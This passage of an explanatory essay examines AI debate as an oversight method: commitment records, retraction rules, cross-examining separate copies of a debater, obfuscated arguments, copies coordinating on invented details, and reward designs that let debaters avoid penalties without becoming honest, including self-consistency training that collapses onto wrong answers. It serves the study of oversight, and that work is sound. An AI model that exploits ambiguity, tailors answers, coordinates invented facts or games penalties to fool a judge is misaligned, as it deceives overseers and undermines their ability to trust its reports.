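The formal ranking measures how well participants play under dialogue rules, not whether their statements are true or consistent. A participant lost only by conceding or retracting, so a stubborn model could contradict its own list of commitments and still do well if it never admitted the contradiction. Each model also judged for itself whether it had conceded, and the instructions to the agent teams ranked conceding and retracting as the least persuasive moves.

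The study also had fewer debates than the 231 possible pairs of participants, and the highest-placed model setup, Mistral Medium on its own, never debated a person. The study covered one topic, and its models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models might rank quite differently.

The bookkeeping was also unreliable. On 60 test sentences, the three models scored about 0.6 out of 1 at identifying the move. They often confused asking why with asking a neutral question, which is harmless here because neither changes a debater's list of commitments. But when the researchers left out both moves, GPT-4o's score rose only to about 0.75, so it was still mislabeling some claims, reasons, concessions and retractions. A judge who penalized debaters based on such a record would raise false alarms. Debaters should at least be able to see each entry and dispute it.

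### Why a record might favor true answers

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, expected commitments to help the debater that tells the truth. They imagine two debaters that disagree about whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, before a judge who can inspect only one pixel. The first says that a brown patch in the middle is the dog's ear. The second replies that it is a collar on a white cat. Each reply adds a claim that the debater's later replies must be consistent with. Eventually one debater contradicts its answer or an earlier claim, or says something specific enough for the judge to check, such as that a certain pixel is white.

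Suppose a picture shows a dog and one debater claims it shows a cat. Each detail that debater invents has to fit all its earlier ones, as well as any pixel the judge might inspect. Keeping a record of its claims makes this harder the longer the debate goes on. An honest debater can take each new detail from the picture, and true statements about one picture can't contradict each other.

Kovařík and Carey thought commitments were probably critical to the success of debate, but they didn't prove it, because their mathematical model has no commitments. Debaters in the model can only reveal individual features of the world, and they can't lie or make general claims. The debate always reaches the right answer if each debater has at least one turn for every feature the question depends on. If there is one more feature than each debater has turns, the answer can be as wrong as possible.

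Suppose the question is whether 100 switches are all on, and each debater has 99 turns. If all the switches are on, the honest debater can reveal only 99 of them, and a judge who expects switches to be off will still think the last one is off. Commitments could fix this, as they did in the dispute about prime numbers. If the opponent had to say which switch was off, the judge could check that one switch.

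The model also leaves out biased judges, manipulation, collusion and debaters of unequal skill. A more serious problem for moral disputes is that the argument depends on the judge being able to check a pixel. If a debater tells a complete and consistent but false story about a cat, the judge can catch it only by looking at the picture. On the transplant list, the judge can check an estimate of how long a patient will live, but has nothing similar to check when the dispute is about Principle.

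### Changing one's mind

An honest debater sometimes discovers that it was wrong, and it would be penalized for admitting this if it could never remove a commitment from the record. Krabbe points out that someone who never retracts anything, even when faced with strong arguments, is hardly a reasonable person to argue with. But unrestricted retraction can ruin a discussion. In one of his examples, a speaker agrees that a man is trustworthy. When the other speaker concludes that they must accept the man's statement, the first replies that perhaps the man isn't trustworthy after all.

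The strictest rule is to forbid retraction. This stops a tailoring debater from reversing itself, but it also forces an honest debater to defend a mistake or lose, and it encourages every debater to be vague. Walton and Krabbe limit the rule to short stretches of a discussion. If one speaker refuses to accept something that seems to follow from their own position, the other can demand a side debate in which nobody may retract anything. A speaker who loses the side debate must accept the point, and can retract it later only by also retracting one of the earlier statements that led to it. In the transplant example, the opponent could demand a side debate about whether Principle really puts the disabled patient lower on the list.

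At the other extreme, *Risk Agoras* (McBurney and Parsons, 2000) lets speakers withdraw a claim whenever they like. It describes a system for scientific debates about whether a chemical causes cancer, in which every theory is provisional. Speakers must retract a claim before asserting its opposite. They can also keep a claim but add a condition or lower their stated confidence in it. These options would suit an honest debater, but one that tailors its answers could satisfy the rule against contradiction by announcing a retraction before every reversal.

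Krabbe prefers to make retraction "just a bit costly." In his system, a retraction damages the speaker's own case, as when the defender lost Fact along with Principle. A judge could also deduct points, though the right number depends on what a debater in training would learn from the penalty. The drawback of any fixed penalty is that a tailoring debater will accept it whenever the reversal is worth more, while an honest debater is penalized for correcting a mistake.

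A judge could instead allow a retraction if the debater gives a reason, which then goes on the record and binds the debater in other cases. A debater that withdraws Principle on the grounds that only gaps caused by age should count must then deny priority to the professional's child in Question 3. It must also either show that its new view still supports Verdict 1 or forfeit the win it gained by using Principle. The table shows how each rule would affect the tailoring debater and an honest debater that has found a mistake.

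| Rule | Tailoring debater | Honest debater |
|---|---|---|
| No retraction | Stuck with its first answer | Must defend its mistake or lose |
| Free retraction | Retracts before each reversal | Corrects itself at no cost |
| Retraction at a fixed cost | Reverses whenever the gain is larger | Pays to correct itself |
| Retraction with a binding reason | Can reverse, but has fewer options later | Corrects itself if it can say why |

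None of these rules affects a consistent but wrong debater, which has no wish to retract anything.

Krabbe argues that speakers who withdraw their own claims are giving in and shouldn't have to explain why. That is sensible in a single dispute, where the retraction helps the other side. But over several questions, a retraction can help the speaker, because a debater who won Question 1 by relying on a principle could win Question 2 by dropping it.

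Requiring a binding reason has two weaknesses. A debater could give a reason so narrow that it never applies again, so the opponent needs to test it on further cases, as with any other invented distinction. An honest debater may also detect an error before it can explain it. The judge could accept an admission of error without an explanation, provided the debater gives up any win that depended on the mistake.

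### What courts do with a changed story

Courts have two main ways of dealing with people who change their story. The milder one applies to witnesses. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a lawyer can confront a witness with an earlier statement that conflicts with the testimony, and the witness normally gets a chance to explain or deny it. The witness may stick to the new story. The jury hears both versions and decides how far to trust the witness.

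Judicial estoppel, a stricter rule, stops a party that has won with one position from later taking the opposite one because its interests have changed. The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *New Hampshire v. Maine* (2001). In the 1970s, the two states disputed lobster grounds, and the boundary at sea depended on a 1740 decree that put the border at the "Middle of the River." New Hampshire agreed that this meant the middle of the main shipping channel, and the Court set the sea boundary on that basis in 1977. In 2000, New Hampshire sued again, claiming that the border ran along the Maine shore, which would have given it the whole river and a naval shipyard. The Court refused to consider this claim because it contradicted the state's earlier position.

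The Court considered whether the new position clearly conflicted with the old one, whether the party had persuaded a court to accept the old one, and whether the change would give it an unfair advantage. All three conditions hold for a debater that wins Question 1 with Principle and then denies Principle to win Question 2. The second condition would not hold for its opponent, which lost Question 1 by arguing that life expectancy should not count, if it also changed sides. It makes sense for courts to allow a losing party to do this, since they never relied on its argument. In a debate, a loser's reversal is still a sign that it argues whatever helps it win, so the judge should know about it.

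The U.S. Supreme Court allowed for exceptions, distinguishing New Hampshire's reversal from those caused by a change in public policy or in essential facts. The full opinion, on FindLaw, also leaves open an exception for a party whose earlier position came from "inadvertence or mistake." New Hampshire said it would never have agreed in the 1970s if it had known the history. The Court replied that the same historical records were available then and that New Hampshire had every reason to consult them.

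This test would work well for facts. A debater can reasonably change its verdict because of new survival data, but not because of a figure that was already in the original case file. But the test is too strict for moral reasoning, where people often change their minds without learning any new facts. Question 2 contains no information about the patients in Question 1. It only makes the debater notice an implication of the principle that it could have worked out from the start.

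Estoppel also does little to establish the truth. The Court declined to decide which state was right about the history. In the 1970s, it had accepted the shipping-channel reading of the decree even though its own special master had studied the evidence and concluded that the decree meant the geographic middle of the river. The doctrine is meant to protect courts from manipulation, and judges apply it at their discretion. According to *Reassessing the Doctrine of Judicial Estoppel*, the federal appeals courts had still not agreed on a single approach nearly fifteen years after the decision.

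For AI debate, treating debaters like witnesses is a better default than estoppel because it lets them explain a contradiction, and an honest change of mind may convince the judge. Estoppel suits the narrower case in which a debater has already won with a statement, tries to win again with its opposite, and can't explain what changed.

### How far the record should reach

A record of a single debate is easy to keep, but it misses a tailoring debater's reversals from one debate to the next. Catching those requires a record that spans debates, which soon becomes too large to check completely. A thousand statements contain 499,500 pairs, and checking every pair would still miss conflicts that arise only among three or more statements. In the transplant list example, Principle, Verdict 2 and a fact about how long the patients would live conflict only when all three are combined.

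A system that Jim Mackenzie published in 1979 suggests a way to limit the work. As Prakken describes it, speakers answer only for the immediate consequences of what they have said. Someone who accepts $p$, that $p$ implies $q$, and that $q$ implies $r$ must answer for $q$, but not yet for $r$. The opponent must draw out longer chains one step at a time. In AI debate, the judge could likewise ignore conflicts until the opponent points one out, and penalize the debater only for failing to resolve it. An honest debater would then not have to foresee every implication of its views.

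Only positions the debater chose freely, and its reasons for them, should count as commitments, as when comparing answers across judges. Developers also have to decide when the debater sees its record. Models don't normally remember earlier sessions, so a debater that never sees the record may contradict itself without knowing it. But if it sees the record before answering, it can fit the new answer to the old ones. The judge could take the answer first and then show the debater any conflict, or question separate copies that can't see each other's answers.

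Holding a new version of a model to the old version's commitments is harder to justify. Developers often release a new version to correct the old one's mistakes, and a binding record would preserve those mistakes. But if every update erased the record, a developer could escape an awkward commitment by retraining the model. New Hampshire was still the same state when it was held to what it had argued some 25 years earlier, but it is less clear that two versions of a model are the same debater.

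A reasonable compromise is to use the old record as a test. The new version would answer the old questions without seeing the earlier answers, and would then have to explain any verdict that differed. It would not lose points for the change, but the explanation would go on its own record. The hospital would also get a list of the changed verdicts, since it may have used the old advice to rank patients.

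## Questioning separate copies of the same debater

A debater can get around a record of its commitments by wording its statements ambiguously. A team at OpenAI ran into this problem in 2019, in debates where people played the AI debaters. To address it, the team used cross-examination, in which each debater can question separate copies of the other that can't see one another's answers.

### One phrase, two meanings

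In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates about puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. One person honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. The early debates were unreliable even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them, partly because the dishonest debater could ignore awkward questions. The team then had debaters argue in short claims, with each round focused on one disputed claim from the round before. This made questions harder to dodge, but a 250-character limit left little room to say exactly what a claim meant.

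In one puzzle, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. A floating object pushes aside its own weight in water, and the air weighs almost nothing, so losing it hardly changes the water level. But the ice does sink lower once the air stops holding it up, so the truth of "the iceberg's displacement increases" depends on whether the air bubble counts as part of the iceberg.

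| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Does its displacement increase? | Would an increase raise the water level? |
|---|---|---|
| The ice alone | Yes | Not necessarily, because the ice may only fill space the air had occupied |
| The ice and the air inside it | No | Yes |

The argument works only if both claims are true under the same meaning, and neither meaning makes both true. If the honest debater denied that the displacement increases, the dishonest one could say it meant the ice alone. If the honest debater denied that the water would spill, the dishonest one could say it meant the ice and air together. The honest debater could try to explain the switch, but judges found such explanations hard to follow, and they didn't work reliably.

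A judge can't simply penalize ambiguous language, because honest debaters use it too. In this puzzle, even "weight" had two reasonable meanings. Ambiguity can also spoil a debate in which nobody wants to deceive. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro and colleagues worried that models trained to be truthful would converge on the same position and express it in different words.

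### Asking the debater as it was

The procedure that Barnes and colleagues devised has four steps:

1. When a debater makes a claim, the system saves a copy of the debater as it was at that moment. With a language model, this only requires a fresh session that contains the debate up to the claim and nothing after it.
2. The opponent writes a short question about the claim, such as whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the ice and air or only to the ice.
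3. The copy answers without knowing which part of the argument the opponent plans to attack. The opponent can put the same question to more copies, perhaps ten in all.
4. The opponent chooses which part of the argument to attack and quotes a question and answer to the judge.

A debater that exploits ambiguity benefits from waiting to hear its opponent's argument before choosing a meaning. The copies can't wait, so they have to pick a meaning in advance. If most of them say the iceberg is just the ice, the honest debater quotes that answer and points out that the water doesn't have to spill. If most say it includes the air, the honest debater replies that the air escapes instead of sinking lower, so the combined displacement doesn't increase. If the copies contradict each other, the honest debater shows the judge both answers. The judge has instructions to assume that one debater is perfectly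 honest, so convincing evidence of deception decides the debate.

The same method works on a false count of prime numbers. Suppose a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10 (there are four), because there are three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10." If "between" includes 5, the two primes are 5 and 7, and the debater has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the second count is wrong, because the only prime in the range is 7. In the team's example, the opponent asks what "between" means, and the answer is "greater than 5 and at most 10," so the mistake is in the second count.

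A program can write the questions instead of the opponent. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) describes one that reads a model's explanation of an answer and writes yes-or-no questions, each paired with the reply that would fit the explanation. It then puts the questions to the model and flags any reply that doesn't match.

People can't be copied, so the OpenAI team proposed that human debaters work in pairs. One member of each pair leaves the room when the debate starts. If a debater seems to have changed what a claim meant, the opponent can call in the debater's partner, who sees the debate only up to that claim and answers the same question as the debater. The opponent's own partner then reads both answers and tries to tell which came from the person who had left the room. If the guess is correct, the opponent wins, because it suggests that later parts of the debate influenced the debater's answer.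 The team had not tested this version.

### How often copies disagree

Suppose each copy picks the first of two meanings with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $k$ copies pick the first meaning with probability $p^k$ and the second with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the probability that they all agree is

$$p^k + (1-p)^k.$$

For a debater with no settled meaning, $p$ is 0.5. Five copies then agree $2 \times 0.5^5 \approx 6\%$ of the time, so the opponent finds a conflict about 94% of the time. An honest debater with a clear meaning in mind also makes occasional mistakes. If 5% of its answers are wrong, five copies agree $0.95^5 \approx 77\%$ of the time, and the opponent finds a conflict the other 23% of the time.

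Barnes and colleagues let the opponent ask a question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. With ten copies, the honest debater's chance of at least one conflict rises to 40%, and it rises to more than 99% if the opponent puts each of twenty different questions to five copies. A judge who sees only the conflicting pair can't tell this honest debater from one that had no settled meaning.

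The judge should therefore see every answer to a question, including those that don't help the opponent, and should expect some slips. The last column of the table shows the results when a conflict counts only if each meaning gets at least three of the ten answers.

| Debater | 5 copies, any conflict | 10 copies, any conflict | 10 copies, at least 3 answers for each meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No settled meaning ($p=0.5$) | 94% | 99.8% | 89% |
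| Usually gives one meaning ($p=0.9$) | 41% | 65% | 7% |
| Honest, with 5% slips ($p=0.95$) | 23% | 40% | 1% |

The stricter rule rarely catches a debater that gives one meaning 90% of the time, but the opponent doesn't need a contradiction. It can hold the debater to its usual answer and attack whichever part of the argument is false under that meaning. If the debater then switches to the other meaning, it contradicts about nine of its ten copies.

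### What the theory gains

In the idealized 2018 version of debate, the judge could settle any problem in PSPACE. Barnes and colleagues showed that cross-examination extends this to NEXP. A problem belongs to NEXP if every yes answer has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a computer could check step by step. NEXP contains PSPACE, and computer scientists believe it is larger.

To see where the extra power comes from, suppose a debater lies about the result of a computation whose intermediate states are too big for the judge to read. The debater describes the state at the start, the middle and the end. If the descriptions were exact, at least one half of the computation would contain an error, and the opponent could say which, as it could with the prime counts. But the debater can give only a loose description of the middle. Some exact states that fit this description follow from the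 start, and others lead to the false ending, but none do both. So whichever half the opponent attacks, the debater can choose a state that makes that half correct, just as it could choose a meaning for "the iceberg."

In cross-examination, the opponent can ask separate copies of the debater for any single digit of any state. If the copies answer consistently, the debater has in effect written out the whole computation before the debate began. The opponent can then narrow the dispute to one false step, which involves few enough digits for the judge to read. If their answers conflict, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction.

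*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives a simpler procedure for problems that the debaters have time to work through. One debater writes out its entire reasoning, and the other names one step it says is wrong. The judge reads only that step and the few earlier steps it depends on. If the conclusion is false, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest opponent can find it by redoing the work. If every step is right, the opponent loses whichever one it names. The number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the reasoning.

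People don't always agree about a single step, so a second version of the procedure uses probabilities. In one example, the debater reviews research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. It leaves out a study because of a clear flaw and estimates that 75% of people would agree the study has one. If the opponent objects, human raters look at that study, and the debater wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%. The number of raters depends on how much small errors in such estimates could change the final result. If that sensitivity doubles, the judge needs about four times as many judgments.

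On the transplant list, a debater could explain how it ranked several hundred patients, and its opponent could object that it had misread one patient's kidney test. The judge would then look up only that test. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated that a judge can in principle decide a debate by reading 23 bits of it, if a circuit of a million logic gates can compute the answer.

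These results depend on strong assumptions. The 2023 procedure assumes that someone with enough patience could check the debater's full reasoning. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a version of the reasoning that people can follow may be far too long for an AI to write, even when the AI's own version is short. The procedure also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgments very accurately and that those judgments are reliable, so biased judges would still be a problem even if they had only one step to check.

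The NEXP result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, the judge can trust only conclusions in a much smaller class, MA. These are roughly the conclusions with a proof short enough for a fast checker to verify with a small chance of error.

### Evasive answers

A copy that says very little can avoid committing itself or contradicting the others. In one of the 2019 debates, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice were denser in some places than in others. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" density meant and then asked a question of its own.

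If the debater complains about a question, Barnes and colleagues suggest rephrasing it. If the debater still won't answer, the opponent can quote the refusal. A debater that won't say whether a claim is true then can't use that claim in its argument. This rule is sensible because an argument needs some definite claims to support its conclusion. Still, the team thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat cross-examination.

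The debater can also give a definite answer without regard to the question. A reader of the team's proposal noticed that partners in the two-person version could answer yes to everything. The reader suggested randomly reversing the question, so that one partner might hear "Is the animal a dog?" and the other "Is the animal not a dog?" This would also help with language models, since some of them lean toward "no" on moral questions regardless of the wording.

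### Copies that think alike

Police question suspects separately because people who have agreed on a false story usually haven't agreed on every detail. Copies of a language model may be better than people at inventing the same details independently.

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave people and 16 language models tasks such as naming a letter or a city. Some had an incentive to give the same answer as an unseen partner, and others to give a different one. When the incentive was to match, two copies of a model gave the same answer 72% of the time, compared with 31% for two people. When the incentive was to differ, the copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy made little difference.

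This kind of agreement does no harm when the copies are asked about an ambiguous phrase. If every copy says that the iceberg is only the ice, $p$ is close to 1 and the debater has committed itself. Agreement is dangerous when the fact is invented. Suppose a debater makes up a survey of transplant surgeons and the opponent asks the debater's copies which city the survey took place in. They may well name the same city, and the judge may take this as confirmation that the survey is real.

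Asking for several details helps. If two copies matched on each detail 72% of the time, independently, they would match on all five details only 19% of the time. That is still far above the 0.3% expected for two people who matched on each detail 31% of the time. The rates for an invented survey could differ, because the experiment asked about simple categories, not an elaborate lie.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) also found in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* that models often coordinate as well as people or better, especially with models from the same family. More reasoning didn't help GPT-OSS-120B, which sometimes wrote a long justification and then picked the first option in the list. An opponent can disrupt this habit by shuffling the options for each copy. The opponent should also word questions neutrally, because copies that can tell which claim is under attack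 can all pick the convenient meaning.

Training could also be unstable. Barnes and colleagues imagine two teams of two playing rock-paper-scissors, where all four players are copies of each other. Teammates lose unless they both make the same move, and they can't agree on one in secret. If a team picks its moves at random, its players will often fail to match. If it always plays rock, the other team can work this out and always play paper. The first team should then switch to scissors, and so on without end. The researchers think cross-examination has the same problem. If so, it has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies where neither side would gain by changing its own.

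A dishonest debater is in a similar position, because its copies need to agree on a meaning the opponent can't predict. An honest debater's copies can all give the meaning it intended, even if the opponent predicts it. So the instability may matter less once debaters have learned to win honestly, but nobody knows whether training would teach them to.

### When both sides expect to win

Copies of a model can also disagree because they are on different sides of a debate. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models debate six policy questions over three rounds. After each of its speeches, a model privately stated its chance of winning. The two sides' chances should add up to 100%, so comparing them is a negation check in which each debater answers one half.

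| Opponent, over 60 debates each | Average chance of winning after first speech | After last speech |
|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| An identical copy | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| An identical copy, after being told the odds were 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides finished with estimates above 75%. If both gave the average final estimate of 83.3%, the conflict would score about 0.59 on the betting formula from the forecasting research. The election forecaster that gave 60% to each of two opposite outcomes scored only 0.04.

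Prasad and Nguyen call such pairs of estimates logically impossible. That is too strong a claim for a single debate, because each model gave its estimate before reading the opponent's latest speech, and two debaters with different evidence can both have reason to be hopeful. The averages are harder to justify because only one side can win each debate, so accurate estimates couldn't average more than 50% over many debates. The models also became more confident as they read more of the other side's arguments. Asking them to consider why the opponent might win reduced the increase to about three percentage points.

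This conflict shows the estimates were wrong, even though nobody could reliably say who had won. The AI judges disagreed with one another and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate. They also favored the side opposing the motion, which won about 70% of the time. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may estimate their chances better.

In the debates between identical copies, the two debaters differed only in their assigned side and what they had written for it. A copy saved partway through a debate also has a side, so its opinion of how strong its argument is deserves little trust, though it is a better source on what the argument means. The judge could find out how much the side affects an answer by putting the same question to a copy that has read the debate but has no side to defend.

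### Arguments too large to check

Questioning separate copies can expose a debater that knows where its argument fails, or one that hasn't decided what it means. It doesn't help when neither debater knows where the error is.

In a 2019 debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther, the honest side was fairly sure that an argument was wrong but couldn't find the flaw. The argument used the Bernoulli principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, and seemed to show that one pipe would squirt farther. Elizabeth Barnes, who was playing both sides, was confident that the pipes must squirt equally far if nothing lost energy, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. A copy of the dishonest debater might well agree that perpetual motion is impossible. The honest side could quote that, but it still couldn't say which step of the argument was wrong.

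Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. In their simplest example, the question is whether RSA-2048, a huge number from cryptography, has any prime factors. The honest debater can show that it does with a test that detects composite numbers without factoring them. The dishonest debater picks a number $X$ and claims there are no prime factors below $X$ and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without finding a factor. Every copy of the dishonest debater can repeat both claims without contradicting itself.

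In this example, a judge might notice that finding factors is much harder than following the test, and therefore distrust the dishonest argument. Judges had no such clue in the physics debates. Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying, and saw no reliable way to tell these arguments from honest ones, which can also be long and depend on every step.

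Newer debate rules penalize arguments this fragile. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice defends a claim by saying that two thirds of the published papers on it are correct and support it. If no more than half actually do, she has wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers, which is at least a quarter of those she counted. Her opponent Bob can pick one of her supporting papers at random and have at least a one-in-four chance of finding an error.

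If Alice had instead said that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one false paper could overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the new rule, Bob can win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. When each paper's correctness depends on further claims, Bob repeats the procedure. With three such levels, his chance of reaching an error in one attempt is at least $1/4^3$, or 1 in 64, whereas an exhaustive check could involve $99^3$ claims, nearly a million.

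For problems that can be broken down in this robust way, Li and colleagues proved that honesty is each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. They also proved that no other rule whose only information about human judgment comes from verdicts can do substantially better on these problems. The rule avoids some obfuscated arguments by rejecting some sound ones, because an honest argument that depends on every step being correct would still lose.

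### When the disputed word is "fair"

Moral words can switch meanings as easily as "the iceberg" can. Suppose a debater defends ranking transplant patients by expected years of life with this argument:

1. Ranking by expected years is fair.
2. If a ranking is fair, no patient has good reason to object to it.
3. Therefore, no patient has good reason to object to ranking by expected years.

If "fair" means that the hospital applies one rule to everybody, claim 1 is true, but claim 2 is doubtful because the disabled patient in Question 2 might have good reason to object to such a rule. If "fair" means that each patient gets what they are owed, claim 2 is plausible, but in making claim 1 the debater assumes most of what they were supposed to prove.

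The opponent can ask ten copies which of these meanings of "fair" they intend. If they disagree, the judge learns that the argument has no settled meaning. If they agree that "fair" means one rule for everybody, the opponent can attack claim 2 with the case of the disabled patient, and cross-examination has helped as much as it did in the iceberg example.

If the copies agree on the other meaning, the opponent has to attack claim 1. In the iceberg debate, the judge could settle the remaining question with physics or by testing it in a tub of water. In the debate over ranking patients by expected years, what remains is the original moral question of whether that ranking gives patients what they are owed, and more copies won't answer it. Even unanimous agreement is weak evidence, because the copies have the same training and their opinions are far from independent.

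Barnes and colleagues mostly avoided this difficulty by looking for questions with one clearly right answer, but they had trouble with several that turned out to be underspecified. One reader remarked that people can settle a dispute like "Are viruses alive?" by understanding the details and dropping the category "alive". That is harder with questions of value, because someone may still have to choose between two actions, as the hospital must still put one of the patients first even if it stops asking whether a ranking is fair.

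Even an honest debater may lack an exact definition of "fair". Its copies might define the word differently but apply it to the same cases, as people often do. The opponent should therefore ask separate copies for verdicts on Questions 1 to 4 as well as for definitions. If the verdicts vary no more than repeated answers to the same question would, the different definitions are probably harmless. If the copies call the same ranking fair when the shorter-lived patient is old and unfair when that patient is disabled, the debater has to name the relevant difference between the two cases.

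When a debater can't say what it means by "fair," the judge can ask it to make its argument without the word. The debater would then have to claim that, because the hospital ranks everyone by expected years, the disabled patient has no good reason to object. The judge can see without questioning any copies that this conclusion doesn't follow.

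## What a penalty teaches a debater

A judge who catches a contradiction can count it against the debater in that debate. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses and training makes the best-rewarded ones more likely, so a penalty for the contradiction also changes how the debater argues in later debates. Developers would hope that the penalty teaches honesty, but the debater can also learn to avoid it by giving dishonest answers in which the judge finds no contradiction.

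### A simple payoff

Suppose a debater's reward is its chance of winning, $W$, minus a penalty $\lambda$ times $E$, the chance that someone exposes a conflict among its answers:

$$\text{payoff} = W - \lambda E$$

The rates in this table are illustrative, not measured. They are based on the assumptions that tailoring wins most often and that the consistent but wrong debater is defending a popular mistake.

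| Debater | $W$ | $E$ | Payoff, $\lambda=0$ | Payoff, $\lambda=0.25$ | Payoff, $\lambda=0.5$ | Payoff, $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.475 | 0.45 |
| Tailoring | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.475 | 0.25 |
| Consistent but wrong | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.575 | 0.55 |

Honesty pays better than tailoring when

$$0.50 - 0.05\lambda > 0.70 - 0.45\lambda,$$

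which simplifies to $0.40\lambda > 0.20$, or $\lambda > 0.5$. The same calculation shows that the consistent but wrong debater overtakes the tailoring one at only 0.25. So as the penalty rises from zero, the best strategy switches from tailoring to consistent error, and honesty is never the best. A larger penalty doesn't help, because the honest debater and the consistent but wrong one lose the same $0.05\lambda$, and the gap between them stays at 0.10.

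A penalty can close that gap only if the consistent but wrong debater is caught more often than the honest one. That could happen if the wrong debater's view depended on facts the judge can look up, or if it needed other principles to win other debates and they clashed with its mistaken one. If its exposure rate were 0.25, the honest debater would score higher whenever $\lambda$ exceeded $0.10/0.20 = 0.5$. But an honest debater that is still refining its principle might be caught more often instead. If its exposure rate were 0.15, a penalty of 1 would double its disadvantage from 0.10 to 0.20.

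Related questions can hurt a debater that is wrong but never contradicts itself. To stay consistent about expected years of life, it has to rank the professional's child above the manual worker's child in Question 3, which many judges will dislike. If such questions cut its win rate from 0.60 to 0.45, its payoff at a penalty of 1 would be 0.40, below the honest debater's 0.45. The win rate falls because judges dislike the implication, not because of the penalty, and this helps only if they are right to dislike it.

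False alarms matter when they affect some debaters more than others. If they add the same amount to every debater's exposure rate, every payoff drops equally and the ranking stays the same. But if they raise only the honest debater's rate, from 0.05 to 0.25, the penalty needed to make honesty beat tailoring doubles to 1, and at a rate of 0.45 no penalty is large enough.

The designers also have to decide who receives the reward a penalized debater loses. If nobody does, the two debaters' rewards no longer add up to a fixed total, and both do better when neither looks for conflicts. Transferring the lost reward to the opponent restores the fixed total and gives the opponent a reason to look for conflicts, but also a reason to invent them, so someone has to check each accusation against the record of what the debater said.

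### Avoiding conflicts without becoming honest

Training rewards a debater for lowering its exposure rate, so the rates in the table won't stay fixed. If the tailoring debater cut its rate to 0.10 and still won 65% of the time, its payoff at a penalty of 1 would be 0.55, well above the honest debater's.

The easiest way for a debater to look principled is to state a vague principle. "The hospital should give due weight to benefit" fits any ranking of any two patients. One countermeasure is to give the principle to a separate model, ask it to predict the debater's verdicts on new cases, and deduct points from the debater if the predictions are little better than guesses. This would catch a debater that tailors its verdicts to each case, but also an honest one that weighs several considerations that are hard to put into a rule. Letting debaters add worked examples to their principle would reduce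 these false alarms, but it would also give a debater that prepares its examples well another way to look principled.

A debater can also hedge by saying that every question is close. The judge could respond by increasing the reward for a win with the debater's stated confidence, so that a debater who always claims 52% confidence would get little. But this encourages an honest debater to overstate its confidence on questions that are close. In forecasting, developers can prevent that by scoring probabilities against what happened. In a moral dispute, they can only score them against the judge's verdict, which would train the debater to predict the judge.

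Suppose instead that the tailoring debater refuses to state any principle, which cuts its exposure rate from 0.45 to 0.05. If it still won 70% of the time, its payoff would be 0.65 at a penalty of 1. Refusing would be worse than honesty only if it lowered that payoff by more than 0.20, either because judges find bare verdicts unconvincing or because the rules deduct points. The same 0.20 loss would reduce the payoff of an honest debater with sound judgment but no theory to explain it from 0.45 to 0.25, which is what the tailoring debater earns when it states its reasons and gets caught at the usual rate. A milder rule would accept a verdict without a principle but not let the debater use that verdict to support anything else.

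### One answer for everything

A debater can avoid every conflict by applying one simple rule to all questions. Researchers have seen an extreme version of this in models rewarded for agreeing with themselves. In majority-vote training, a model answers the same question many times and earns a reward for each answer that matches its most common one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer toward 1, whether or not that answer is right. If a model starts by giving a wrong answer 45% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, training will tend to make it give the wrong one every time.

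*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, after 846 steps of such training on science questions. One question asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water, and another asked for the maximum speed of a wheel. In both cases the model's reasoning contained the correct result, but its final answer was 0. Since all its attempts agreed on 0, it received the full reward. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports a similar collapse on math problems, where accuracy on new questions fell just as the reward for agreement jumped.

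*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tried to make this harder by giving a model each math problem in two wordings and rewarding its answers to one wording for matching the majority answer to the other. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B-Base solved problems from two tests after different kinds of training.

| Training reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.4% | 3.8% |
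| Agreement on one wording | 79.8% | 15.8% |
| Agreement across two wordings | 81.2% | 15.1% |
| Matching the correct answer | 82.6% | 17.2% |

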